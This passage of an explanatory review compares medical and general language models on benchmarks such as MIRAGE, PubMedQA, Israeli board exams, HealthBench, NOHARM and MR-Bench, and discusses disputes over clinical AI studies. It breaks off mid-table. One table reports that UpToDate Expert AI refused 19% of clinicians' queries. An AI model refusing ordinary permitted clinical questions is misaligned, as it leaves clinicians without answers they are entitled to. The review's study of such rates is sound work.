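The largest test was MIRAGE, which Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, assembled from five existing question sets. More than half of its 7,663 questions come from MedMCQA and a sixth from MedQA. The rest are other exam questions and questions about research findings. Some questions have only two or three options, so guessing would score about 27.6%. The models received no documents. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a 95% confidence interval of ±1.2 points for each score.

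| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Five votes | At least 128 tokens | At least 512 | At least 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1B | 34.6 | 27.7 | 27.3 | 37.1 | 41.4 | 46.2 |
| Gemma 4B | 44.1 | 40.2 | 41.7 | 45.5 | 51.7 | 49.1 |
| MedGemma 4B | 47.2 | 46.6 | 49.2 | 48.0 | 50.1 | 50.6 |
| Gemma 27B | 55.3 | 58.4 | 61.2 | 62.1 | 64.2 | 66.8 |
| MedGemma 27B | 59.9 | 61.7 | 76.9 | 58.1 | 75.1 | 80.1 |

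With direct answers, size matters most. Going from Gemma 4B to Gemma 27B adds 11.2 points, while medical training adds 3.1 at 4B and 4.6 at 27B. The three general models lie close to the line

$$\text{accuracy}\approx 34.9+14.4\,\log_{10}N$$

where *N* is the number of parameters in billions. (The paper prints a constant of 21.6, which does not reproduce its own predictions.) On this line, doubling the parameters adds 4.3 points, so medical training at 27B is worth about one doubling. Three points are too few to justify extending the line to larger models.

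The results change when the models have to reason for at least 1,024 tokens. The general 27B model now scores 17.7 points higher than the general 4B model. Medical training adds 13.3 points at 27B but only 1.5 at 4B. Reasoning adds 20.2 points for MedGemma 27B, 11.5 for Gemma 27B and no more than 5.0 for either 4B model.

Statisticians call this an interaction: the effect of one factor depends on another. For medical training and reflection it is

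$$I=(y_{MR}-y_R)-(y_M-y_0)$$

Here $y_0$ and $y_M$ are the general and medical models' scores with direct answers, and $y_R$ and $y_{MR}$ are their respective scores with forced reflection. At 27B the interaction is 13.3 − 4.6 = 8.7 points, with an interval of about ±2.4 if the errors in the four scores are independent, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. At 4B the interaction is −1.6 points, which could easily be due to chance.

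Combining all three factors produces a larger gain beyond the sum of their separate effects. Starting from Gemma 4B with direct answers, size alone adds 11.2 points, medical training alone 3.1 and reflection alone 5.0, a total of 19.3. Making all three changes adds 36.0, so nearly half of the improvement comes from combining them. It makes little sense to assign medical training a fixed share of that improvement, because it adds 3.1 points when introduced first and 13.3 when introduced last.

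Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula conclude that tests with simple prompts underestimate the benefit of medical training. That seems right for the 27B model on these questions, since MedGemma 27B's lead over Gemma 27B also grew to 15.7 points with five votes. But the lead does not grow steadily with the amount of reasoning. With a minimum of 128 tokens, MedGemma 27B was 4.0 points behind.

Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting lowered the scores of the small general models, by 6.9 points at 1B and 3.9 at 4B, and left the 1B model no better than guessing. It raised Gemma 27B's score by 3.1 points. The paper puts the size at which this prompting starts to help at about 8B parameters, but that is an assumption, because the experiment included no models between 4B and 27B.

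### Israeli board examinations

MIRAGE favours MedGemma in one respect, because the model was trained on thousands of similar questions. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) lists 182,806 MedMCQA questions and 9,275 MedQA questions among the training data. These came from the training portions of the two sets, so MedGemma was not necessarily trained on the test questions themselves.

Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula also used 655 questions from Israel's 2022 residency examinations in five specialties, because these questions are less likely to be in any model's training data. With fewer questions, the confidence interval widens to ±4.1 points.

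| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Five votes | At least 512 tokens | At least 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1B | 28.4 | 21.5 | 31.2 | 36.9 | 39.5 |
| Gemma 4B | 35.7 | 34.0 | 37.6 | 52.5 | 50.2 |
| MedGemma 4B | 37.3 | 36.9 | 37.0 | 42.1 | 43.2 |
| Gemma 27B | 48.1 | 53.6 | 52.1 | 53.9 | 51.0 |
| MedGemma 27B | 48.1 | 54.5 | 57.3 | 56.9 | 60.3 |

The next table sets the effects on the two tests side by side, in percentage points.

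| Change | MIRAGE, direct | MIRAGE, 1,024 tokens | Board exams, direct | Board exams, 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model, 4B to 27B | +11.2 | +17.7 | +12.4 | +0.8 |
| Medical model, 4B to 27B | +12.7 | +29.5 | +10.8 | +17.1 |
| Medical training at 4B | +3.1 | +1.5 | +1.6 | −7.0 |
| Medical training at 27B | +4.6 | +13.3 | 0.0 | +9.3 |

When the models answer directly, size again matters most, and medical training adds nothing at 27B. With 1,024 tokens of reflection, size no longer matters most for the general models, because Gemma 4B gains 14.5 points and Gemma 27B only 2.9, which brings them level. With reflection, medical training adds 9.3 points at 27B but lowers the score by 7.0 points at 4B.

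A difference between two of these scores has an interval of about ±5.8 if their errors are independent, so the 0.8, 1.6 and 2.9 could all be chance. The 9.3 is more solid. Because both models answered the same questions, Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula compare models with McNemar's test, which considers only the questions that exactly one of the two got right:

$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Here *b* is the number of questions that only MedGemma answered correctly, and *c* is the number that only Gemma did. MedGemma 27B got 395 right and Gemma 27B got 334, so *b* − *c* is 61 and *b* + *c* is at most 581. That makes $\chi^2$ at least 6.4, above the usual threshold of 3.84, so the lead is significant however the two models' errors overlap. The loss at 4B is also significant unless exactly one of the two models was right on more than 551 of the 655 questions, which is very unlikely.

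Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula hypothesize that medical training hurt the 4B model by pushing it towards confident, stock clinical answers, so that it used further reasoning to justify mistakes instead of correcting them. The training method may explain why medical training helped the 27B model. Google trained MedGemma partly on a larger model's responses to medical questions, and if those responses contained reasoning, a prompt that requires an immediate answer would suppress much of what the 27B model had learned. Google's own figures also show a larger gain at 27B. On MedXpertQA, which was not used to train MedGemma, *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports a gain of 2.6 points at 4B and 10.0 at 27B. At 27B, though, Google lists extra reasoning for the medical model only, so the 10.0-point gain combines the effects of medical training and extra reasoning,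 which this experiment separates.

Combining size, medical training and prompting adds more than the sum of their separate gains on MIRAGE, but not on the board exams. There, size, medical training and reflection separately add 12.4, 1.6 and 14.5 points to Gemma 4B's score, a total of 28.5, but together they add only 24.6. The 3.9-point shortfall is well within chance, but a surplus as large as the one on MIRAGE would have been visible.

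No model reached the 65% pass mark. The 849 physicians who took these examinations had median scores of 70% to 80%, depending on the specialty. MedGemma 27B scored 60.3%, within the range of the lowest-scoring quarter of physicians.

### Reflection when the answer is in the text

The third test was PubMedQA, which has yes, no or maybe questions taken from the titles of research articles. One question is whether statins before heart bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation afterwards. *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) paired each question with the article's abstract but removed the conclusion, so a reader has to work out the answer from the results. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula ran all 1,000 questions with and without the abstract. The interval is ±2.9 points.

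| Model | No abstract, direct | No abstract, 1,024 tokens | Abstract, direct | Abstract, best setting | Abstract, 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1B | 40.2 | 40.1 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 59.0 |
| Gemma 4B | 24.2 | 40.1 | 60.3 | 76.0 | 65.3 |
| MedGemma 4B | 33.4 | 39.1 | 73.1 | 76.5 | 63.8 |
| Gemma 27B | 21.2 | 42.1 | 60.0 | 72.2 | 61.3 |
| MedGemma 27B | 43.3 | 50.0 | 74.7 | 77.4 | 70.1 |

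When the models answer directly, including the abstract raises scores by 18.3 to 39.7 points, more than any other single change in the experiment. With the abstract, size hardly matters, since Gemma 27B does no better than Gemma 4B, but medical training still appears to add 12.8 points at 4B and 14.7 at 27B. A small prompt change can replace most of that gain at 4B. With at least 128 tokens of reasoning, Gemma 4B reaches 76.0%, within half a point of MedGemma 4B's best score. The best scores are close to the 78.0% that a human annotator achieved without seeing the conclusions.

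MedGemma's advantage here is partly suspect. PubMedQA has only 1,000 questions with expert labels, 500 of them reserved for testing, and this experiment used all 1,000. Google lists 1,000 PubMedQA examples in MedGemma's training data. Even if Google left out the reserved questions, MedGemma may have trained on many of the other 500.

When the models are given the abstract, long reflection lowers their scores. Each model scores 7.3 to 12.7 points lower with the 1,024-token minimum than at its best setting, a drop that Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula call overthinking. Picking the best of eight settings after the fact slightly exaggerates the drop, but it is still 6.0 to 11.4 points when measured from the 128-token minimum for every model. Compared with direct answers, only the two medical models end up clearly worse, or close to it, by 9.3 points at 4B and 4.6 at 27B.

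The paper attributes the loss to answers that start right and end wrong. With the abstract, MedGemma 4B changed 13.2% of its initially correct answers to wrong ones. MedGemma 27B did so for only 1.8% on MIRAGE, where it had no documents. The two results differ in model, questions and documents, so they are weak evidence that the abstract explains the difference. Testing one model with and without the abstract would have been a better comparison.

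The wording of the reflection prompt may also have lowered scores when the abstract was included, because it tells the model to look for alternatives. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula reply that the same prompt improves scores when there is no abstract, but pointless second-guessing can lower high scores and raise low ones. Suppose a prompt made a model switch a random fifth of its answers to either of the other two options with equal probability. A model that began with 75% right would fall to 62.5%, and one that began with 25% right would rise to 27.5%. Such switching cannot raise a score far above chance, so it does not explain the gains on MIRAGE, but it could explain much of the loss with the abstract. Testing differently worded prompts of the same length would show whether the wording is responsible.

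Other models show a similar weakness. In *Model and Task-Aware Test-Time Scaling Strategies*, repeated revision also lowered PubMedQA scores when the prompts included the abstracts. In *MedFact* (2025), which tests how well models find errors in Chinese medical texts, forcing the medical model m1-32B to reason for longer did not improve its performance and made it more likely to criticise correct statements.

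Voting avoids the problem and uses a similar number of tokens. With the abstract, five votes matched or beat direct answers for every model, with the largest gain, 10.1 points, for Gemma 27B. The level of agreement also helps indicate whether an answer is reliable. On the four-option questions, all five chains agreed in 15.3% of cases where the final answer was right and in 0.7% where it was wrong. If half of a model's answers were right, a unanimous vote would be right about 96% of the time, but only 8% of questions would get a unanimous vote.

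Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula calculate that Gemma 4B with the abstract and brief reasoning costs about a tenth as much per question as MedGemma 27B, for nearly the same accuracy. Almost all of that difference is a charge of $0.0013 per question for medical training, which Google has already done, and anyone can download the trained model. Without the charge, both models cost roughly $0.0001 per question. The smaller model still fits on cheaper hardware and answers in an estimated 2.8 seconds instead of 8.9.

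### Doubts about the low scores

Without the abstract, half of the 40 PubMedQA scores are below the 33.3% expected from guessing, though a few only slightly, and none reaches the 55.2% that always answering yes would achieve. The most likely reason for these low scores is that the models often answered "maybe", which is a sensible reply to a question about an unseen study but is correct only 11% of the time. If so, part of the gain from reflection came from answering yes or no more often. The problem is not limited to Gemma, since Xiong and colleagues measured 39.6% for the 2023 version of GPT-4 under similar conditions.

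MedGemma 27B's score of 59.9% on MIRAGE when answering directly is harder to explain. Google reports that the model scores 86.2% on MedQA and 72.4% on MedMCQA, which supply 5,456 of MIRAGE's questions. At those rates it would get 4,126 of them right. Its MIRAGE score means 4,590 correct answers in total, which would leave 464 of the other 2,207 questions, or 21%, while guessing would get about 34%. MedGemma must therefore have done much worse on the exam questions here than in Google's tests.

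Google's figures for MedGemma 27B include extra reasoning, so a direct answer should score lower. But Google lists no extra reasoning for Gemma 27B, and the same calculation for that model implies only 30% accuracy on the remaining questions. The direct-answer prompt or the grading seems to have lowered both models' scores. If so, part of the 20.2-point gain from reflection is accuracy that a developer with a better simple prompt would already have. The estimates of the effect of medical training may also be off, since Google's figures for the 4B pair differ by 11.7 points on MedQA, far more than the 3.1 points on MIRAGE.

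An odd result from forced reflection supports the same conclusion. Forced reflection begins with the same prompt as the ordinary chain of thought, and the models usually write 100 to 200 tokens per response, so a 128-token minimum should change little. Yet on PubMedQA with the abstract, it raised MedGemma 4B's score from 56.2% to 75.2%. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula attribute the low score to erratic reasoning, because voting over five responses also restored it. They may be right, but if so, a single chain of thought is a poor baseline for this model.

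The grading looks reasonably reliable. A model judge, Mistral Small 3.1, decided whether each answer matched the correct option, and a human evaluator agreed with it on 198 of 200 answers. The confidence intervals account for that error rate, but not for the possibility that a prompt suits one model better than another, which Jeong and colleagues had found could reverse the result when comparing a matched pair of models.

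The paper ends by comparing MedGemma's 60.3% on the board exams with 87.7% on MedQA, as though both came from the same set-up. Google obtained the 87.7% with its own prompts and its own form of extra reasoning. The fair comparison within the experiment is between 80.1% on MIRAGE and 60.3% on the board exams. That gap is still wide, and some of it may reflect harder questions on the board exams.

All five models belong to one family, none is larger than 27B, and Google did not release any of them as a reasoning model. In the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), Google's general model Gemini 3 Pro scores 95.1% on MedQA, compared with 85.3% for MedGemma 27B. A frontier model that already reasons at length might gain much less from forced reflection, just as o1-preview gained little from most of Medprompt. Every question was multiple choice, so the experiment did not test whether longer reflection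 would improve a discharge summary or a reply to a patient.

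## Retrieval and commercial clinical tools

PubMedQA supplies the right abstract with every question. In a clinic, a program has to find the right document itself, and it may find the wrong one or none.

### From question to sourced answer

Buskila built a simple retrieval system to help 4B models with MedQA questions. It works in five steps:

1. Before any question arrives, the program cuts its documents into passages of 512 tokens. Neighbouring passages overlap by 50 tokens, so a short sentence at the boundary stays whole in one of them. An embedding model converts each passage into a vector.
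2. For each question, the program joins the text and the four answer options into a query and converts that into a vector too.
3. It finds the passages whose vectors are most similar to the query's and drops any with a cosine similarity below 0.7.
4. It ranks the remaining passages by meaning and shared words together, and keeps the best three.
5. It adds these to the prompt with a note that they may be irrelevant, and the model answers.

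The ranking score is

$$0.6\,s_{\text{meaning}}+0.4\,s_{\text{words}}$$

where $s_{\text{meaning}}$ is the similarity of the two vectors and $s_{\text{words}}$ measures how far the passage and the query use the same words. Comparing meanings lets a search for "pain on urinating" find a passage that says "dysuria". Comparing words helps with exact names, such as leukocyte esterase. Suppose a passage on ordinary bladder infections scores 0.80 for meaning and 0.30 for words, and a passage on chlamydia scores 0.72 and 0.60. The totals are 0.60 and 0.67, so the passage on chlamydia ranks higher.

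Commercial tools for doctors usually search guidelines, research articles and expert summaries, and they cite their sources so that the doctor can check them.

Each step can fail. The collection may not contain the answer, or the search may return passages on bladder infections because they resemble the case more closely. The model may then overlook a good passage or rely on a bad one. A real citation may also fail to support the sentence it follows. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked all 4,979 references that one commercial tool gave in response to 150 prompts. They confirmed none as fabricated but did not test whether the references supported the tool's claims.

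### When documents help

Buskila ran Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B on all 1,273 MedQA test questions, with and without retrieval. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.4 | 47.3 |
| MedGemma 4B | 53.3 | 51.4 |

Medical training added 6.8 points, while neither effect of retrieval was statistically significant. The retrieved passages still changed many answers. With them, Gemma got 156 questions right that it had got wrong without them, and 145 wrong that it had got right. Both models nearly always repeated their answers when asked again, so random variation explains few of these changes. Retrieval seems to have helped and misled the models about equally often. The 95% interval around Gemma's gain is roughly ±2.7 points, which is consistent with a small benefit but not with one as large as that of medical training.

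The passages came from explanations attached to the Indian exam questions in MedMCQA. Buskila suggests that these explanations may not be authoritative enough, and that MedQA questions depend more on combining findings than on looking up a fact. Buskila also suggests that MedGemma may have already known much of the material, which is plausible because Google had trained it on MedMCQA questions. The remaining suggestion, that a 4B model has trouble using three passages while solving a problem, fits less well with the Gemma experiment, where the right abstract raised Gemma 4B's PubMedQA score by 36 points.

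*MedMeta* found a much larger benefit. Each model had to write the conclusions of 81 published meta-analyses, which combine the results of several studies. It worked either from the title alone or with abstracts of the original studies. Three language models acting as judges scored each conclusion from 0 to 5 against the published one. In the search conditions, the model split the title into smaller questions, and a program searched for five or ten abstracts for each question among 25,000, of which 2,250 belonged to the 81 meta-analyses.

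| Model | No documents | All the right abstracts | Search, five results | Search, ten results | Falsified abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 2.90 | 3.16 | 3.03 | 3.17 | 1.01 |
| MedGemma 27B | 2.17 | 2.72 | 2.68 | 2.46 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 27B | 1.77 | 2.58 | 2.37 | 2.31 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.27 | 2.72 | 2.53 | 2.63 | 1.03 |

Without documents, MedGemma leads Gemma by 0.40, a significant difference. With the right abstracts, the lead shrinks to 0.14 and is just short of significant (*p* = 0.054), so MedGemma may keep a small advantage. Its lead is 0.31 with five search results per question and 0.15 with ten. The right abstracts also make up for a smaller model size, since Qwen3 8B matches MedGemma 27B when both have them.

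The two experiments differ mainly in what the documents contained. *MedMeta* included only meta-analyses whose conclusions a model had judged possible to infer from the abstracts, so the answer was always in the text and the task was to summarise it. In Buskila's experiment, the passages were explanations of other exam questions. They might describe the right disease, but the model still had to work out which disease the patient had. *MedMeta*'s search was also fairly easy, because the irrelevant abstracts were chosen at random. A real search of the medical literature returns many nearly relevant studies, which are harder to reject.

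When the researchers reversed the factual claims in every abstract, all seven models they tested wrote coherent but false conclusions and scored lower than when they were given only the title. This test was extreme, since no accurate abstract remained to contradict the false ones. But a clinical tool may well retrieve outdated advice or a retracted study, and these models would probably repeat it.

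### Three general models against two clinical tools

Doctors with a clinical question can use a general model or a product made for medicine. OpenEvidence is free for verified US clinicians and carries advertising. UpToDate Expert AI, from the publisher Wolters Kluwer Health, costs an individual about $699 a year. Researchers at the hospital system NYU Langone Health compared these two products with three frontier models in *Nature Medicine* (Vishwanath and colleagues, 2026, *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*).

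The systems answered 500 questions from MedQA, 500 from HealthBench, and 100 queries that clinicians had put to NYU Langone's internal version of GPT during their work. For the 100 clinician queries, the researchers also included the AI summaries that appear in Google Search. Twelve physicians rated the answers to these queries from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Three physicians rated each answer. Dennstädt lists the scores in *Medicine*, a report for the German news site heise.

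| System | MedQA (%) | HealthBench (0–100) | Clinicians' queries (1–4) | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 | 1–3% |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 | 1–3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 | 19% |
| Google AI Overview | Not tested | Not tested | 3.27 | 6% |

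The general models led on all three tests, but by different margins. On MedQA, Claude answered only three more questions correctly than OpenEvidence, which could easily be chance. The gap on HealthBench was at least 14 points. On the clinicians' queries, the three general models scored significantly higher than the other three systems, with no significant differences within either group. The physicians often disagreed about individual answers, usually by one point, but all 12 ranked the general models above the clinical tools.

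UpToDate's refusals probably account for part of its low rating. The 1,800 ratings cover every response, so they seem to include the refusals. If each refusal had received the minimum rating of 1, UpToDate's other responses would average about 3.7, about the same as the best general model. The true average is probably lower, since a physician might reasonably rate a refusal highly for safety.

OpenEvidence had the lowest mark for clarity, 2.84. Vishwanath and colleagues conclude that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge, but the physicians' comments only partly support this. In their notes on low-scoring answers, physicians described OpenEvidence's answers as disorganised 13 times, but they also mentioned missing clinical content 15 times and the omission of something important for safety 12 times. No general model had more than four notes about safety omissions. The notes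 were optional, and the researchers sorted them into categories afterwards, so the counts are only a rough guide. The rates at which physicians flagged harmful content or invented facts did not differ significantly, though 100 queries are too few to detect a difference in rare errors.

### What the reviewers objected to

In the published *Peer Review File*, one reviewer objected that OpenAI had created HealthBench, that an OpenAI model was the only judge, and that another OpenAI model had come first. In response, Vishwanath and colleagues replaced the single judge with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They also added the clinicians' queries, which they now regard as their primary evidence. The three judges are the same general models that the study tested, so their HealthBench scores may still be too high. This problem does not affect the physicians' ratings.

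The same reviewer criticised the researchers for typing questions into the clinical tools' websites but accessing the general models through an API, a connection for other programs that avoids the website's hidden instructions and length limits. The researchers replied that the clinical tools offered no public API. They also declined to standardise the answers' length or format, because layout is part of what a doctor gets from a product. That is reasonable for comparing products, but it leaves open whether a poor score is due to the language model or the website around it.

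MedQA and HealthBench are public, so the general models may have trained on their questions, which may have widened the gaps on those tests. This cannot explain the whole result, because the general models also led on the clinicians' queries, which were private. However, outsiders cannot repeat the test on the private queries, which came from a single hospital system and from clinicians who had chosen to ask GPT.

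The reviewer also doubted that two products could represent clinical AI in general. Vishwanath and colleagues removed their comparison of the two groups and now compare only individual systems, but the paper's title still refers to specialised clinical tools as a class.

The researchers also disclosed in their replies that they had put the public questions to the clinical tools between September and November 2025, but tested the general models in February 2026. Part of the gap on MedQA and HealthBench may therefore be due to several months of progress. They tested all the systems on the clinicians' queries in February.

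### The vendors' response and a rival study

Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence asked *Nature Medicine* to retract the paper. The company alleged that the researchers had requested access to its API to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed the relevant interests. OpenEvidence's other main argument was contamination, which it also raised in a LinkedIn post discussed by Kucharski in *Benchmark bickering*. In *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, Palmer (2026) reports that Peter Bonis, Wolters Kluwer's chief medical officer, argued that models used as judges favour answers that resemble their own. Two outside researchers Spichak interviewed found the clinicians' queries the most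 convincing part of the study. One of them, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, added that physicians may prefer general models partly because those models write more fluently.

Three days after the paper appeared, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison. The result was Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, in which OpenEvidence came first. The study used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence, plus 187 from HealthBench. Each of 149 physicians saw pairs of anonymous answers to questions from their own specialty and chose the better one, or called a tie. In the main analysis they saw no citations. A system's win difference is

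$$\frac{\text{wins}-\text{losses}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

so a system that wins 45% of its comparisons and loses 15% has a win difference of 30 points. The table gives the results for OpenEvidence users' questions, in percentage points.

| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

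None of the researchers works for OpenEvidence, and they chose their statistical methods in advance. But OpenEvidence supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. It invited 12,000 physicians, and 1.2% completed the survey. About half of the graders had an OpenEvidence account, and OpenEvidence's lead was smaller, but still present, among those without one. Answer length explains some of GPT-5.5's poor result, because physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate and GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons. Length does not explain OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini, whose answers were about as long as OpenEvidence's.

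Feng and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagree partly because clinicians ask GPT and OpenEvidence different kinds of questions. Oermann told Palmer that the NYU queries were short, while those in the rival study were much longer. Different queries cannot fully explain the disagreement, because the studies also disagree about HealthBench questions. OpenEvidence was far behind on these in the NYU study, but physicians in the rival study preferred its answers, with a win difference of 14.1 points for accuracy.

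The two studies graded answers differently, however. In the NYU study, model judges checked HealthBench answers against fixed criteria, whereas Feng and colleagues asked physicians which of two answers was better. Feng and colleagues also tested a version of OpenEvidence that was about nine months newer. A simple bias of model judges against clinical tools is less likely to explain the different results. When GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude judged the same pairs as the physicians, they generally agreed that OpenEvidence was best, although they ranked the other systems differently and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers.

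### Measuring harm

One of the *Nature Medicine* reviewers mentioned NOHARM, a benchmark on which a specialised system narrowly beat the best general model. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *First, do NOHARM*. It uses 100 cases in ten specialties, based on written questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. The researchers changed details to protect patients and sometimes added missing information.

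For each case, language models suggested possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, and physicians checked the combined list. Three physicians then rated every one of the 4,249 actions from 1 to 9:

| Rating | Meaning | Error | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 8, 9 | The system should recommend it | Leaving it out | Mild, moderate, severe |
| 4, 5, 6 | Uncertain value | None | None |
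| 3, 2, 1 | The system should not recommend it | Recommending it | Mild, moderate, severe |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. For a simple urinary infection, the system should order a urine test and standard antibiotics, and should not prescribe opioids or send the patient to the emergency department.

The first version tested 31 models. The best made at least one severe error in about one in 11.5 cases, and the worst in one in 4.5. A system that recommended nothing would have done so in one in 3.5. Omissions accounted for 76.6% of severe errors. None of model size, age or reasoning ability significantly predicted the safety score. Larger models and reasoning models were better only at avoiding actions of uncertain value.

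The specialised system in that version, a clinical retrieval tool called LiSA 1.0, scored highest for completeness (67.1%), but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for safety (69.5%). LiSA and four general models were statistically indistinguishable on severe errors. The reviewer's description of a narrow lead therefore fits completeness but not safety.

The July 2026 version shows a much clearer advantage for clinical tools. Palmer reports that tools from OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. The differences among the four tools were not significant. The test did not include UpToDate Expert AI. Wu and colleagues changed the grading between versions, so the new rates are not directly comparable with the old ones.

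This is the strongest evidence for specialised tools, because the researchers were independent of the vendors and used real consultations. However, before the final test, Wu and colleagues had entered the 100 cases into major clinical tools and shared the results with the companies, so they could have adjusted their products to the benchmark. The grading program also often counted an action as missing if an answer only implied it, which favours products whose answers spell out every test and follow-up visit. Many of the clinical tools did better without the researchers' instructions, probably because their makers had already written suitable ones. Some of their advantage may therefore come from prompt engineering.

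General models and clinical tools may also work well together. In the best three-system combination in the first version of NOHARM, Llama 4 Scout answered first, then Gemini 2.5 Pro and finally LiSA revised the answer to remove harmful advice. In the July version, such combinations helped only when the final reviewer was a strong model.

### Smaller results in favour of specialised tools

*Battle of the Bots* tested 15 AI tools on 126 questions about bone and joint infections, based on international guidelines. OpenEvidence and Microsoft Copilot scored highest, closely followed by ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenEvidence was significantly better than only five of the other 14 tools. Copilot is a general assistant, so its high score is evidence that a tool does not need to be specialised in medicine to answer guideline questions well.

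*GastroGPT* reports a wider lead for a model specialised in digestive diseases. Blinded experts gave the model 8.1 out of 10, compared with 7.0 for Claude, 5.7 for Google's Bard and 5.2 for GPT-4. However, the model's developers ran the test, which used only ten simulated cases, and the general models are now several generations old.

### Why product comparisons do not isolate a cause

A clinical product combines a language model with a search program, a collection of documents, hidden instructions, a page layout and rules about when to refuse. The vendors in these studies do not disclose which language models they use, so OpenEvidence might run on a model much smaller than Gemini or one of similar size, with or without medical fine-tuning. We therefore cannot tell from either the NYU result or the NOHARM result whether model size matters more than medical training. Vishwanath and colleagues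 acknowledge that they cannot say why the clinical tools did worse.

Both head-to-head studies let the general models search the web, so neither tested retrieval against no retrieval. They compared web search with the vendors' own document collections, and the products also differed in other ways.

Adam Rodman, a physician and outside researcher whom Spichak interviewed, looks up simple facts such as drug doses in OpenEvidence and takes difficult cases to a general model. This fits the controlled experiments, in which documents helped most when they contained the answer. A vendor could test this explanation by running its language model on the same questions with its own document collection, with web search and with no documents, while keeping the instructions and layout the same. It could then replace only the language model, using its base model to measure what medical training adds to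 the product, or a larger model of the same generation to measure what size adds.

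## Whether exam gains carry over to patient records and harder tests

Most published gains from model size, medical training and prompting were measured on exam questions. A hospital needs to know whether a model that does better on MedQA will also do better on its own patients' records. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* reports one of the few direct tests, in which the same medical models and base models answered both exam-style questions and questions made from hospital admissions.

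### Small medical models on exam-style questions

The researchers tested 13 medical models, all with fewer than 10 billion parameters, on eight question sets, including MedQA, questions about rare diseases and a set of Chinese cases. Twelve of the models had a higher average score than their base models. BioMed-R1-8B had the largest relative gain, 19%, scoring 0.613 against 0.515 for Llama 3.1 8B. MedGemma 4B gained 17%, scoring 0.516 against 0.440 for Gemma 3 4B.

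The exception, ClinicalGPT-R1, scored 20% below its base model, but its published parameters seem to be faulty. When the researchers asked it how to stop a cough, it repeated its advice several times and then discussed the sodium-potassium pump and a problem in set theory. Its score is therefore weak evidence about the effect of medical training.

Qwen3-8B, which had no medical fine-tuning, scored highest at 0.660. The smaller Qwen3 4B Thinking, at 0.625, also scored above every medical model. Part of Qwen3-8B's lead over BioMed-R1 comes from its better Chinese. On the Chinese cases, it scored 0.668 and BioMed-R1 scored 0.404. Without those cases, the lead shrinks from 0.047 to 0.017.

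The comparison may also slightly favor the medical models, because the researchers tested them with their developers' prompts where available and used a single plain prompt for the general models.

### How MR-Bench turns admissions into questions

The survey's record-based benchmark, MR-Bench, draws on MIMIC-IV, a large database of de-identified hospital records. The researchers picked 250 admissions at random from each of four periods, 1,000 in all, because drugs and guidelines change over the years. They then prepared each admission as follows:

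1. A program collects the patient's diagnoses, procedures and drugs, and drops rare ones. GPT-4o shortens the long official names of diagnoses and procedures.
2. GPT-4o extracts four things from the notes: the history of the present illness, earlier illnesses, allergies, and the drugs the patient was taking on arrival.
3. For the medication task, the program hides part of the prescription list, and the model has to choose what is missing. For the procedure task, the model has to choose the procedures that the patient had.
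4. The program adds wrong options to make eight in total. More than one option can be correct.

The wrong options for procedures come from other patients, while those for drugs come mainly from a database of harmful drug combinations. If the hidden drug is the blood thinner warfarin, a wrong option might be a drug that causes bleeding when combined with it. This tests safety less directly than it seems to, because the model cannot see that the patient takes warfarin. The interaction is only a reason not to choose both drugs, and it doesn't help the model decide which one belongs on the list.

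MR-Bench treats what the hospital did as the correct answer, though that is not always the only reasonable choice. Two doctors might prescribe different antibiotics for the same pneumonia, and MR-Bench would mark one of them wrong. The model also sees the patient's coded diagnoses, which hospitals normally assign at the end of a stay, so it has information the admitting doctor didn't have. Still, it has to work from a real patient's details, which nobody wrote to point to one answer.

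### Gains that vanish and gains that grow

The table leaves out the faulty ClinicalGPT-R1. Each change is relative to the base model.

| Medical model | Base model | Exam average | Change | MR-Bench | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 0.516 | +17.3% | 0.269 | −27.4% |
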